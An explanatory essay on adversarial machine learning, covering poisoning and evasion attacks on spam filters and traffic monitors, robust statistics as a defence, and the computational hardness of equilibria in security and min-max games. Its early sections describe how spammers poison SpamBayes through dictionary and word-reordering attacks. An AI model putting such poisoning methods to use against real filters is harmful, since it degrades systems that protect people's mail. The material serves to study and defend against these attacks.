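# Why adversarial games are hard to solve, and when robust statistics is a workable defence against poisoned data

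## What is the game between an attacker and a system that learns from data?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of systems that learn from data when somebody who wants them to fail can influence that data. It developed in computer security, where spam filters, virus detectors and network monitors began to learn their rules from examples instead of getting them from a programmer. Game theorists treat the builder of the system and the attacker as players who each try to anticipate the other, and work out what each should do. Robust statisticians, whose field dates from the 1960s, assume that bad data makes up a limited share of the whole and look for estimates that such a share cannot move far, without trying to predict the attacker's plan. One argument connecting the two approaches is that the game is in general too hard to solve, and that robust statistics is a practical substitute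 when the threat is contaminated data.

### A spam filter that retrains on its mail

SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, is a useful example because anybody can supply part of its training data. The program counts how often each token (a word or other string of characters) appears in spam and in legitimate mail, and uses these counts to give the token a spam score. It then combines the scores of the tokens in a new message to label it spam, legitimate or unsure. From time to time the user retrains the filter on new mail, some of which spammers wrote. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) contrasts this reliance on outside data with ordinary computer security, where engineers draw a clear boundary between the system and the outside world.

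*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes a spammer who plans to send the advertisement "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" He first sends harmless messages with nearly the same words in another order, such as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only counts single words cannot tell the two apart. Once it has trained on the harmless messages as legitimate mail, the advertisement has a good chance of getting through, unless it also contains words that strongly indicate spam.

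A spammer can also make the filter block legitimate mail. In a dictionary attack, he sends messages containing thousands of ordinary words. The user correctly marks them as spam, which raises the spam score of each of those words. The filter then starts sending legitimate messages to the junk folder, until the user gets frustrated and turns it off, which lets the spam through. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) reports that when attack messages made up 1% of the training mail (101 messages added to an inbox of 10,000), a list of common words from Usenet discussion groups made SpamBayes misclassify 19% of legitimate messages. An idealised attack, with every possible token in each message, raised the figure above 95%.

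Both of these are *data poisoning*: the attacker tampers with the data from which the system learns. In *evasion*, he leaves the training data alone and tampers with the inputs to the trained system, for instance by misspelling the words that mark a message as spam or by adding innocent ones. Barreno and colleagues call poisoning attacks Causative and evasion attacks Exploratory. Vepakomma (2021), in *Robustness in train and test time*, makes the same distinction between training time and test time, and puts robust statistics on the training side. An attacker may well do both, as the watch seller does when he poisons the filter and then sends the advertisement.

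### The moves

Barreno and colleagues write the poisoning game down as a sequence of moves.

1. The defender chooses a learning procedure H, a rule that turns any training set into a classifier.
2. The attacker chooses two procedures. One, A_T, determines the distribution from which the training data will come. The other, A_E, will do the same for the inputs that the finished classifier has to label.
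3. A training set X comes out of the distribution that A_T produced, and the defender's procedure fits a classifier to it: f = H(X).
4. A_E, which may make use of both X and f, produces the distribution of new inputs, and a test set E comes out of that.
5. The players add up the cost C(x, f(x), y) over all the examples in E, where x is the input, y its true label and f(x) the label that the classifier gave it.

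The evasion game is the poisoning game without A_T. Only the defender's choice and the random sample determine f in the evasion game, whereas the attacker also influences f in the poisoning game. In both games, the defender chooses a procedure and must use whatever classifier it produces.

The attacker moves second and may know what the defender did. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) set up their version of the game this way in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system's safety should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. SpamBayes has little to keep secret anyway, since its source code is public.

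The cost function represents the attacker's goal. If he wants spam to get through, the defender's cost is high when spam is labelled as legitimate. If he wants to block mail, the cost is high when legitimate mail is labelled as spam. He may also care about very few messages. For example, a dishonest merchant may want a competitor's filter to block one customer's orders, and that harm would hardly change an average over the whole inbox.

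### What it would mean to solve the game

In a toy version of the game, training mail comes from two sources, A and B. The defender has time to vet only one of them, and the attacker can plant messages in only one. If planted messages escape vetting, the defender loses 1 and the attacker gains 1. Otherwise, neither gains or loses anything.

A *best response* is the strategy that does best against a given strategy of the other player. If the defender vets A, the attacker's best response is to plant in B. The defender's best response is then to vet B, which makes planting in A the attacker's best response, and the cycle repeats.

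In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. No pair of fixed choices in this game is an equilibrium, but there is one in which each player picks a source at random with equal odds. The expected loss is then 1/2, and neither player can improve on it while the other keeps choosing this way.

In a *Stackelberg game* the defender commits first and the attacker replies after seeing the commitment. A defender who announces "I vet A" loses 1 for certain. If he announces odds of 70 to 30 in favour of A, the attacker plants in B and expects to gain 0.7. Announcing even odds, but not the result of the coin toss, lowers the expected loss to 1/2. The game of Barreno and colleagues has this form because the attacker sees the learning procedure before choosing.

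The toy game is also *zero-sum*, meaning that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Barreno and colleagues make nearly the same assumption about attacks on learning systems, but "for ease of exposition", and they add that their framework extends to arbitrary costs. Real spammers don't fit the assumption perfectly. When a spammer garbles a message to get it past a filter, the message sells fewer watches, which hurts the spammer without helping the filter's owner. The assumption matters for computation because zero-sum games are often much easier to solve than others.

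When each player has only two choices, one can solve the game by hand. In the spam game, an attack message can contain or leave out each word on a list of 90,000, so there are 2 to the power of 90,000 possible messages, and the attacker must also choose how many to send. Barreno and colleagues call even the ideal dictionary attack intractable in practice because nobody can put every conceivable token into an email, so they use a large word list instead. But a huge number of options does not by itself make a problem hard. A computer can put 100 names in alphabetical order almost instantly, although the number of possible orderings is astronomical.

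Computer scientists therefore classify problems by how the work grows with the size of the input, and they call an algorithm fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of that size. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. School timetabling is NP-hard. Anybody can check a finished timetable for clashes, but finding one without clashes may take a very long search, and most experts believe that no fast general algorithm exists. *PPAD* is a class of problems that always have a solution, so the only difficulty is finding it. One of these problems is finding a Nash equilibrium. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and choices has an equilibrium if the players may randomise, but nobody knows a fast algorithm that finds one in every such game. Both labels describe the worst case over a family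 of problems, and any particular problem in the family may be easy.

### The statistician's version of the attacker

Robust statistics starts from a much thinner description of the opponent. In the model that goes back to the statistician Peter Huber, the observed data comes from a mixture

P = (1 − ε)F + εG,

where F is the well-behaved distribution that the analyst wants to learn about, G is any distribution whatever, and ε is the *contamination share*. In the dictionary attack above, ε is 0.01. Nothing in the formula refers to the attacker's goals, costs or knowledge. Because G is unknown, the analyst assumes the worst about it and looks for an estimate that holds up anyway.

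*Lecture 15* (Bahng and Zhang, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Sam Hopkins at MIT, describes a version with a stronger attacker. Nature draws n clean points. The adversary, who knows which algorithm the analyst intends to run, looks at all of them, picks any εn and replaces them with whatever he likes. The analyst gets the result without being told which points are false. (Bahng and Zhang call this strong model "Huber contamination" and the formula above the "additive mixture", so "Huber contamination" does not always mean the same thing.) In the mixture, bad points arrive at random alongside the good ones, while the strong adversary can also remove the good points that would have revealed the attack.

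This adversary is also stronger than the poisoner in the game of Barreno and colleagues, where A_T fixes a distribution before the training set is drawn. He has unlimited computing power. A guarantee against him holds for every possible choice of the εn points, so the defender can rely on it without finding the most damaging choice or assuming that it is hard to compute.

The guarantee depends on assumptions. Bahng and Zhang show that nothing works once ε reaches one half, because if half the points come from one distribution and half from another, no procedure can tell which half is genuine. They also point out that some assumption about the clean data is necessary even at a contamination of 1%. Suppose that 99% of the readings lie near 10 and 1% lie at a million. The true mean is about 10 if the large values are planted and about 10,010 if they are a genuine part of the distribution, but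 the data are identical in both cases.

According to Barreno and colleagues, Kearns and Li proved in 1993 that an attacker who controls a share β of the training examples can in general stop a learner from reaching an error rate of η if β is at least η/(1 + η). A defender who needs an error rate of at most 10% can therefore fail against an attacker who controls about 9% of the data, whatever learning procedure the defender uses.

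The share ε also describes only one kind of tampering. Huang and colleagues distinguish an insertion model, in which the attacker fully controls a few data points, from an alteration model, in which he can alter every point but only by a limited amount. Spam fits the insertion model, which Huber-type contamination models formalise. The alteration model fits an attacker who adds traffic to a network whose monitor records the volume in each time window, because he cannot create new windows and the existing ones also contain other people's traffic.

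### One bad reading in ten

Nine readings of some quantity run from 9.6 to 10.4 in steps of 0.1. Their mean and their median (the middle value) are both 10. If an attacker adds a tenth reading of 1,000, the sum rises from 90 to 1,090 and the mean from 10 to 109. The median rises only to 10.05, halfway between the fifth and sixth readings, 10.0 and 10.1.

If the attacker writes a million instead of 1,000, the mean rises to 100,009 and the median stays at 10.05. Statisticians measure this difference by the *breakdown point*, the smallest share of false readings with which an attacker can push an estimate arbitrarily far. One false reading is enough to do this to the mean, so its breakdown point shrinks to zero as the sample grows. The median's breakdown point is one half, which is the limit for any method. With four false readings of 1,000 and the six good ones from 9.6 to 10.1, the median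 is still 10.05. With five of each, it is 505, halfway between 10.0 and 1,000, and the attacker can now move it wherever he wants.

The breakdown point registers only total failure. For the effect of a small contamination, statisticians use the *influence function*. Write T(F) for the value that an estimator T gives on the distribution F, and Δ_z for a distribution that puts everything on the single point z. Then

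IF(z) = the limit, as ε goes to 0, of [T((1 − ε)F + εΔ_z) − T(F)] / ε.

The influence at z is the shift per unit of contamination when all the contamination sits at z. Mixing in a share ε at z turns a mean of μ into (1 − ε)μ + εz, which is a shift of ε(z − μ), so the influence on the mean is z − μ. It grows without limit as z moves away from μ. In the example, a share of 0.1 at a distance of 990 shifts the mean by 99. For the median, the influence never exceeds 1/(2f), where f is the density of the data at the median, and a reading of 11 causes the same shift as a reading of a million. Nine readings spaced 0.1 apart have a density of about 1.1, which gives a shift of about 0.045 for a share of 0.1, close to the 0.05 that the attacker achieved.

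When the readings are clean and follow a normal distribution, the median needs about 57% more of them than the mean to reach the same precision. Nelson calls this trade-off between efficiency and robustness fundamental. Barreno and colleagues expect that, for defences generally, a change that improves performance in the worst case will tend to worsen it on ordinary data.

### Where the two-part argument comes from

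Nelson connects the difficulty of the game with robust statistics in the research directions at the end of his dissertation. He writes that competing against an adversary "can be computationally intractable", whereas robust statistics addresses contamination of the training data and offers tools for building learners that withstand it. He gives no proof or reference there for the claim about intractability, and "can be" is much weaker than "is in general". Barreno and colleagues had recommended robust procedures earlier the same year, but they based this on the procedures' high breakdown points and bounded influence, not on the difficulty of the game. Huang and colleagues chose robust procedures because network traffic contains many outliers. An argument for robust statistics that relies on the game being intractable in general therefore goes further than Nelson's remark and needs support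 from elsewhere.

Nelson supported the second half with an experiment on a monitor for traffic on a backbone network. The monitor learns the normal pattern of traffic by principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which data varies most, and raises an alarm at departures from it. An attacker who added enough junk traffic during training to raise the average load on the links by 10% increased the share of later attacks that the monitor missed from 3.67% to 28%. Nelson and his co-workers then built a version that used a robust substitute for principal component analysis. Under this kind of poisoning, it missed about half as many attacks as the original at every level of contamination they tried, which is a useful improvement but some way short of immunity. The experiment is also odd evidence for a theory about contamination shares, because Nelson himself classes this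 attack under the alteration model.

Some of Nelson's doubts about game-theoretic defences concern their assumptions about the attacker rather than computing time. The defender has to write down the attacker's costs, which he hardly ever knows, and assume that the attacker acts rationally on them. Nelson's example is a spam filter from 2004 whose designers adjusted it for optimally disguised spam. It lets some undisguised spam through, because a rational spammer would have disguised it. Such a defence can fail even if somebody solves the game exactly, so this reason to prefer robust statistics would still hold if somebody found a fast algorithm for every game in question.

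Some versions of the game can be solved even though the general problem is intractable. Huang and colleagues note that by 2009 two groups had already computed equilibria for versions of the evasion game. A robust estimate is a practical substitute for solving the game only if it can be computed. The median is enough for estimating a single number, and Nelson could point to robust versions of linear models and other classical techniques. But modern learning systems handle data with thousands of dimensions, and according to Bahng and Zhang the field lacked efficient algorithms for such data until the last decade, so they were not available when Nelson recommended robust statistics in 2010.

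## Which games can be solved exactly, and which cannot?

A defender can guard one of two buildings, and a thief can break into one. The first building holds goods worth 3 and the second holds goods worth 1. The thief gets nothing if he picks the guarded building, and the defender loses whatever the thief takes. Guarding each building with equal probability is a poor choice, because the thief would always go to the richer building and take 1.5 on average. Even odds were the answer in the earlier example, where the defender had to vet one of two equally important sources of mail.

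Let p be the probability that the guard watches the richer building. The thief then expects 3(1 − p) from that building and p from the poorer one, which is unguarded with probability p. He will go wherever he expects more, so the guard should make the two amounts equal. Setting 3(1 − p) = p gives p = 3/4, and the thief then expects 3/4 from either building.

The thief can do the same calculation. If he goes to the richer building with probability q, he expects to gain 1 − q when the guard is there and 3q when the guard is at the poorer one. These are equal at q = 1/4. He mostly robs the poorer building because the guard is mostly at the richer one. Neither player can do better by changing strategy while the other doesn't. Game theorists call the thief's expected gain of 3/4 the *value* of the game.

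### Games that fit in a table

With more buildings, it is no longer obvious which amounts to equalise. For example, a third building with goods worth 0.5 needs no guard, because the thief already expects 3/4 elsewhere. *Linear programming* solves this problem automatically. It is a family of methods for minimising or maximising a weighted sum of unknowns when the constraints are also weighted sums.

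Roughgarden (2018), in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, shows how to write any two-player zero-sum game in this form. Let A_ij be the attacker's gain when the defender picks option i and the attacker picks option j. The defender looks for probabilities x_i and a number v that

minimise v, subject to Σ_i x_i A_ij ≤ v for every attacker option j.

The number v is an upper limit on the attacker's expected payoff. One constraint per option is enough, because randomising cannot raise that payoff above what his best option gives. In the guard's game, the constraints are 3(1 − p) ≤ v and p ≤ v, and the lowest possible v is 3/4.

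The attacker's problem is a linear program as well, and by the duality theorem of linear programming, both problems have the same optimal value. This implies John von Neumann's minimax theorem, which says that a player in a zero-sum game is no worse off for having to announce the probabilities of their moves first. Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that linear programs can be solved fast, so anyone who can write down the payoff table of a zero-sum game can solve the game fast.

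Players can also find the solution by playing repeatedly. In fictitious play, the oldest such method, each player chooses the best response to how often the opponent has made each move so far. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the average payoffs approach the value of the game, but Daskalakis and Pan showed in 2014 that this can take exponentially many rounds if ties between options are always broken in a way that slows convergence.

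A rule that reacts more gradually does much better. Each option starts with a weight of 1. After every round, the player multiplies each option's weight by e^(η × r), where r is the payoff that option would have earned in that round and η sets how fast the player reacts. He then picks his next option with probabilities proportional to the weights. His *regret* is the average payoff of the best single option in hindsight, minus his own average payoff. With n options and T rounds, his expected regret is at most of the order of √(log n / T), whatever the opponent does.

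If both players have little regret, their average mixtures are close to an equilibrium. Let v be the attacker's average gain over all rounds. If his regret is at most ε/2, no option would have earned him more than v + ε/2 against the defender's average mixture. If the defender's regret is also at most ε/2, none of her options would have kept the attacker's gain below v − ε/2 against his average mixture. When both play their average mixtures, the attacker's expected gain lies between these two bounds, so neither player can improve by more than ε.

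This takes on the order of log(n + m)/ε² rounds if the players have n and m options. Squaring the number of options only doubles the number of rounds. But in every round the player has to update a weight for each option, so the rule is still useless if there are too many options to go through.

### When one player's gain is not the other's loss

The ceiling v works because the attacker's gain equals the defender's loss. In Roughgarden's example of a game where this isn't true, two friends choose a restaurant. Alice gets 2 and Bob gets 1 if both go to the Italian restaurant, Alice gets 1 and Bob gets 2 if both go to the Thai one, and both get 0 if they go to different ones.

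This game has three equilibria. Alice and Bob can both go to the Italian, or both go to the Thai. In the third, each goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3, so they often miss each other and each has an expected payoff of only 2/3. In a zero-sum game, all equilibria have the same value, and a player can use a strategy from any of them. In this game, however, if Alice chooses the Italian equilibrium and Bob chooses the Thai one, both eat alone.

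Lemke and Howson published an algorithm for such games in the 1960s. It moves from one candidate solution to the next along a path that always ends at an equilibrium, but in bad cases the path is exponentially long. The theory of PPAD gives a reason to think no fast general method exists.

The standard problem in PPAD is called *end of the line*. It can be described as a city of 2^100 houses, each with at most one arrow leading out and at most one leading in. The full map is too large to draw, but two short programs compute the next house and the previous house from any address. House 0 has an arrow out and none in. The task is to find any other house where a line of arrows starts or stops.

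Such a house must exist. No house has more than one arrow in, and house 0 has none, so somebody who follows the arrows from house 0 can never return to a house already visited. The city is finite, so the line must end. But it may run through much of the city, and visiting every house at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. Nobody knows whether there is a way to use the two programs to find an end without following the line.

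Christos Papadimitriou defined PPAD as the class of problems that one can translate into the end-of-the-line problem. Finding a Nash equilibrium belongs to the class because the proof that equilibria exist works by following such a line. The harder direction is to translate every end-of-the-line problem into a game. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou did this for games with four players. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007) give the full proof for two players in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*. They use the probabilities in the players' mixed strategies to carry out the logical and arithmetical steps of a computation, so anyone who finds an equilibrium has also solved the original problem. Finding a Nash equilibrium is therefore PPAD-complete, which means that it belongs to the class and is as hard as any other problem in it.

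An approximate equilibrium may be good enough for a defender, but how hard it is to find depends on the precision required. Chen and colleagues prove that the problem remains PPAD-complete if the permitted error shrinks like 1/n, or any other fixed power of 1/n, as the number of options n grows. For a fixed error ε, Lipton, Markakis and Mehta found an algorithm that takes about n^(log n/ε²) steps, which grows more slowly than an exponential but faster than any fixed power of n. Roughgarden describes a later proof by Aviad Rubinstein that no algorithm can be much faster for small ε, if the end-of-the-line problem needs almost exponential time.

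PPAD-completeness is different from NP-hardness, although people often treat them as the same. Suppose somebody could translate every school timetabling problem into a game where any equilibrium yields either a timetable or the answer "no". Every game has an equilibrium, so whenever a timetable was impossible, an equilibrium of the corresponding game would be a short proof of this that anybody could check quickly. Most theorists doubt that such proofs always exist, and Megiddo and Papadimitriou concluded that finding an equilibrium is very unlikely to be NP-hard. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes finding an equilibrium as "as close to NP-complete as it could possibly be" for a problem that always has a solution.

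The evidence that PPAD problems are hard is weaker than the evidence that NP-hard problems are. It consists of the long failure to find a fast algorithm, proofs that any algorithm that treats the two programs as black boxes must be slow, and arguments from strong cryptographic assumptions. Typical games may be easier than the worst ones. Bárány, Vempala and Vetta showed that a fast algorithm can find an equilibrium when the payoffs are random. But Chen and colleagues proved that making small random changes to a hard game's payoffs does not in general make it easy, unless every PPAD problem has a fast randomised algorithm.

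### Committing first, and not knowing the attacker

A defender who commits to a strategy first, as in a Stackelberg game, has an easier problem than one who must find a Nash equilibrium. Conitzer and Sandholm showed in 2006 that in a two-player game with known payoffs, the defender can find the best commitment with linear programming, even if the game is not zero-sum.

Suppose the thief still values the goods at 3 and 1, but the owner would lose 2 from a theft at the first building and 4 from a theft at the second, which holds her family papers. If p is at most 3/4, the thief prefers the first building, and the owner's expected loss is 2(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 3/4, where it is 0.5. If p is at least 3/4, he prefers the second building, and her expected loss is 4p, which is at least 3. She should therefore guard the first building just under three quarters of the time, so that the thief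 still goes there, and expect to lose about 0.5. If the two moved simultaneously, she would lose 4/3 on average in the only equilibrium. She loses less when she announces the odds because she can steer the thief towards the building she guards more often.

A defender who commits first can quickly find her best strategy by solving one linear program for each of the attacker's possible replies and taking the best result. The theorem most often used to argue that adversarial games are intractable is about Nash equilibria, and this defender does not need one.

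Solving a separate linear program for each possible reply becomes impractical when the defender does not know which type of attacker she is facing. A spammer with something to sell and a rival who wants to block mail will reply differently to the same filter. With ten types of attacker and ten possible replies for each, there are 10^10 combinations of replies, and each needs its own linear program. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that it is NP-hard to find the best commitment in this *Bayesian* version, where the defender knows only how likely each type is.

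By 2008, researchers working on patrols could solve the Bayesian version exactly with a mixed-integer program, a linear program where some unknowns must be whole numbers. This method ran much faster than checking every combination, but its running time can still grow extremely quickly in the worst case.

Uncertainty about the attacker's type does not by itself cause this exponential growth. If each type gains exactly what the defender loses, she can set a separate upper bound on her loss to each type and minimise the average of these bounds, weighted by each type's probability. With ten types and ten replies each, she then solves one program with 100 constraints instead of 10^10 programs.

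### Too many options to list

An attacker who can replace 10 records in a set of 100 has about 1.7 × 10^13 ways to choose them, not counting the choice of replacements. No computer will solve a linear program with a constraint for each of these, and real training sets have far more than 100 records.

But a defender with 10 guards and 100 buildings has the same number of ways to place them, and her game is easy to solve. The thief's expected haul depends only on the chance x_i that a guard is at the building i he picks. If the goods there are worth w_i, he expects w_i(1 − x_i). The defender can therefore choose the 100 probabilities directly by solving a linear program with 101 unknowns. She minimises v, the most the thief can expect from any building, subject to w_i(1 − x_i) ≤ v for each building, with every x_i between 0 and 1 and a total of at most 10. A standard algorithm then turns the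 probabilities into a random choice among at most 101 actual placements.

*The Mysteries of Security Games* (Xu, 2016) shows when this shortcut is available. In a security game, the defender assigns limited resources to targets and the attacker picks one target. The possible assignments are often restricted. For example, an air marshal who flies out also has to fly back, and a patrol boat covers whatever lies along its route. Xu's main result is that the difficulty of computing an equilibrium depends on the set of possible assignments, not on the payoffs. For any such set, the equilibrium can be computed quickly if and only if the defender's best response can be. This applies to zero-sum games, Stackelberg commitments and the Nash equilibrium that is best or worst for the defender.

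To compute a best response here, the defender treats the attacker's odds as fixed, gives every target a score, and looks for the assignment with the highest total score. If guards can go anywhere, she picks the ten targets with the highest scores. If each guard can cover one target from a personal list, she has to match guards to targets, and fast algorithms exist for this. If each patrol covers a group of targets and the groups overlap, she has to choose the patrols that together cover the most, which is NP-hard. The number of assignments can be enormous in all three cases.

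In practice, one can use a technique called column generation to get from best responses to an equilibrium.

1. Start with a handful of assignments and solve the small game in which the defender may use only these.
2. Take the attacker's odds from that solution and compute the defender's best response among all possible assignments.
3. If it does better than the current solution, add it to the list and solve again. If it does not, no assignment can improve on the current solution, and the full game is solved.

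Xu's result covers all payoffs over a given set of assignments, so a particular game may be easy to solve even when the set is hard in general. It also relies on the simple structure of security games, in which the attacker has few options and only the coverage of each target matters. In *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, Hazan and Koren (2015) studied zero-sum games without this structure, but gave both players a black box that instantly returns a best response. Even then, when each player has N options, any algorithm needs on the order of √N steps to approximate the value of the game, compared with N steps without the black box.

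The square root of 1.7 × 10^13 options is about 4 million, which is manageable, but the spam game has 2^90,000 possible messages, and the square root of that is 2^45,000, which is far too large. So whether a large zero-sum game can be solved often depends on having a fast way to compute a best response, but the game also needs some structure that lets the players learn about many options at once.

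### Security games in use

Security agencies have used solutions to such games for years, which is the best evidence that not all of them are intractable. According to Xu, Los Angeles International Airport uses them to place checkpoints, the US Coast Guard to patrol ports and the Federal Air Marshal Service to assign marshals to flights. The US Transportation Security Administration has tested related methods for screening passengers, and conservation groups have tested them for protecting wildlife in Malaysia.

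In most of these cases, the software computes a commitment, which is a set of odds from which it draws a schedule. It assumes that attackers watch for a while before they act. A system for catching fare evaders on a metro uses the zero-sum solution, because the operator gains what evaders pay in fines and loses what they save in unpaid fares.

Xu notes that many of the algorithms in this software rely on integer programs and heuristics, which can take exponential time or return a schedule that is not optimal. They work in practice because the problems are fairly small. Agencies' use of the schedules is good evidence that they can be computed, but little evidence that they stop attacks. Attacks on airports are so rare that a long period without one would be likely even under a mediocre schedule.

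Detecting fraud or spam involves far more options than guarding an airport, but Roussillon and Loiseau also solve a version of this problem in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*. Their defender can use any classifier and does not know which type of attacker she faces. If 20 yes-or-no features describe a message, there are about a million possible messages and about 2 to the power of a million classifiers.

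The paper first replaces the classifiers with the probability π(v) that the defender flags each message v, since the attacker cares only about this probability for the message he sends. To produce these probabilities, the defender draws a random threshold between 0 and 1 and flags every message whose π(v) is at least as high. The paper then adds the cost of false alarms to the attacker's payoff. This makes the game zero-sum without changing the attacker's choices, because that cost does not depend on what he does.

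Finally, suppose that the defender wants to hold the attacker's gain down to G. If an undetected message v earns him U(v) and a detected one costs him D(v), the lowest detection probability that achieves this is

π(v) = (U(v) − G) / (U(v) + D(v)),

or 0 if the formula gives a negative number. With values of 3 and 1, no penalty for getting caught and G = 3/4, it gives 3/4 and 1/4, which are the guard's odds. The number of guards determined G in that game, whereas here the defender weighs a lower G against the false alarms that it causes. With several types of attacker, she needs one G for each and takes the highest of the resulting probabilities. The whole problem has shrunk to choosing a few numbers.

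Roussillon and Loiseau tried the method in simulations, including a game built from real credit card data. The defender still has to know at least the range of what each type of attacker can gain. In *Large-Scale Strategic Games and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Alpcan, Rubinstein and Leckie (2016) say that the need for this kind of information is arguably a bigger obstacle than computing time. They also call the search for Nash equilibria in large games "often computationally prohibitive".

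The solved detection game is one of evasion. In poisoning, the defender fits one classifier to all the records together, so the damage from ten false records is not the sum of the damage each would do alone. A list of 100 probabilities, one for each record, therefore does not describe the attack the way it describes a guard roster. The attacker can also adjust the contents of each record continuously, and in continuous games even a locally stable solution can be PPAD-hard to find. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proves this for zero-sum games in which each player freely sets a list of numbers between 0 and 1.

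## Why is training against an adversary hard even when the game is zero-sum?

Engineers often protect a classifier against evasion by *adversarial training*: they attack it while it is learning and adjust it until it handles the attacked inputs correctly. Write x for the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), y for the attacker's changes to the inputs, and f(x, y) for the loss, which measures how badly the model does on the changed inputs. The defender has to solve

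min over x of max over y of f(x, y).

The game is zero-sum because the attacker wants to raise the same loss that the defender wants to lower. The defender commits first, because the attacker responds to the trained model. A two-player payoff table with either feature is easy to solve. But in adversarial training, the defender deploys one network instead of randomising over a list of options. The minimax theorem would apply if both players randomised, but the table would need a row for every possible setting of the network's parameters.

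### Which losses are easy

A function is convex if the straight line between two points of its graph never runs below the graph, and concave if that line never runs above it. Moving steadily downhill on a convex function leads to its lowest value. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) starts from the classical result for losses that are convex in x and concave in y. If the players' choices are bounded, a solution always exists, and gradient methods find it fast. They repeatedly move x a little in the direction that lowers the loss most steeply and y in the direction that raises it most steeply. Payoff tables fit the classical result because the expected loss is linear in each player's probabilities when the other's stay fixed.

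Even a neural network with two hidden units can violate both conditions. Suppose it maps an input u to max(0, au) + max(0, bu), where a and b are its parameters. The output is |u| when a = 1 and b = −1, and also when a = −1 and b = 1. Halfway between these settings, both parameters are 0, so the output is always 0. If the task is to compute |u|, the loss is zero at both settings but positive halfway between them, so it is not convex.

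Suppose a record has u = 0 and a correct output of 0, and the attacker can shift u by up to 1 in either direction without changing the correct output. The error is 1 at both ends of that range and 0 in the middle, so the loss is not concave in the attacker's choice either. The loss of a real network, with millions of parameters, has far more of these bumps.

Some adversarial training is easy. Suppose a linear classifier scores an input by a weighted sum of its features, and the attacker can change each feature by at most r. The best attack then lowers the correct answer's score by r times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The defender can subtract that amount from the score and minimise the resulting loss, which is a convex problem for the usual losses.

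### Going round in circles

The best-known trouble with gradient methods shows up in the tiny game f(x, y) = xy, where the defender picks x to make the product small and the attacker picks y to make it large. The solution is x = y = 0. With a step size of 0.1, simultaneous gradient steps are

new x = x − 0.1y, new y = y + 0.1x.

From (1, 0) the players move to (1, 0.1), then (0.99, 0.2), then (0.97, 0.299). They circle the solution about once every 63 steps. Each step multiplies their squared distance from it, x² + y², by 1.01, so the distance grows by a factor of √1.01 per step and reaches about 1.64 after 100 steps.

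There are two known fixes. One is to average the positions, as the players in a repeated table game average their mixtures. The average of the first 100 positions is only about 0.26 from the solution. With a constant step size, the outward spiral eventually spoils the average too, so the steps have to be small enough for the length of the run or shrink as it goes on. The other fix is the *extragradient* method, in which each player works out where an ordinary step would lead, then steps from the original position using the slopes at that look-ahead point. This multiplies the distance from the solution by √0.9901 at each step, reducing it to about 0.61 after 100 steps.

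So the simplest method can cycle even when the game is easy. Cycling in practice is worth noticing, but it doesn't prove that a game is hard. A proof has to rule out every fast method, including those nobody has thought of yet.

### What would count as a solution

Suppose a defender chooses a number x between 0 and 1, and an attacker chooses a number y from the same range. The defender wants to make f(x, y) = (x − y)² as small as possible, and the attacker wants to make it as large as possible. Whatever numbers they choose, at least one of them could do better by switching, so the game has no equilibrium unless the players randomise. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game of this general kind has even an approximate solution.

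Researchers therefore aim for a *local min-max equilibrium*, where neither player can gain noticeably by a small change. For a tolerance ε and a distance δ, it is a permitted pair (x*, y*) such that

f(x*, y*) < f(x, y*) + ε for every permitted x within δ of x*, and

f(x*, y*) > f(x*, y) − ε for every permitted y within δ of y*.

Here ε is the permitted error, not the contamination share. How strict the definition is depends on δ. Let G be the steepest slope of f, and L the fastest rate at which its slope changes. If δ is below ε/G, no move of length δ can change f by ε, so every point counts as an equilibrium. If δ is below √(2ε/L), an equilibrium always exists, and the hardness proofs concern this range. If δ is comparable to the size of the whole space of choices, there may be no equilibrium.

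In the matching game L is 4, so with ε = 0.01 an equilibrium must exist for any δ up to about 0.07. One such equilibrium is x = y = 0.5. If the attacker moves 0.07 away, the loss rises from 0 to 0.0049, which is within the tolerance ε.

Many of the proofs use a closely related target, an approximate *stationary point*, where neither player has a worthwhile direction to move in, judging by the slopes. Its advantage is that anyone can quickly check a point from the slopes.

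### Why minimising alone is so much easier

Suppose that nobody is attacking and the defender only wants to reduce a loss between 0 and 1, which may have any number of bumps. While the slope is at least g, a gradient step of suitable length lowers the loss by at least g²/(2L), where L limits how fast the slope can change. With L = 1 and g = 0.01, each step lowers the loss by at least 0.00005, so she must reach a point where the slope is below 0.01 within 20,000 steps. She gets there quickly however many parameters the model has, though the point may be a poor local minimum or some other flat spot.

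When two players are opposed, the loss no longer tracks progress, since one player's steps lower it and the other's raise it again. Daskalakis and colleagues illustrate the difference with long paths on which each move improves the position of the player who makes it. If both players are minimising, the loss falls all along the path, and its current value shows how far they have come. If one minimises and the other maximises, the same few values can recur, and the path can even close into a loop. A single point on such a path gives very little information about where the path ends.

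### From shared constraints to separate ones

Daskalakis and colleagues proved in 2020 that finding a local min-max equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and that an algorithm that can only query the value and slope of f at chosen points may need exponentially many queries. They proved this for joint constraints, where one player's choice limits the other's options. In their construction, x and y must stay close to each other.

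In adversarial training, the changes that an attacker may make to an image don't depend on the network's weights. The hardness result for games in which one player's moves restrict the other's therefore left open whether games without that restriction are also hard.

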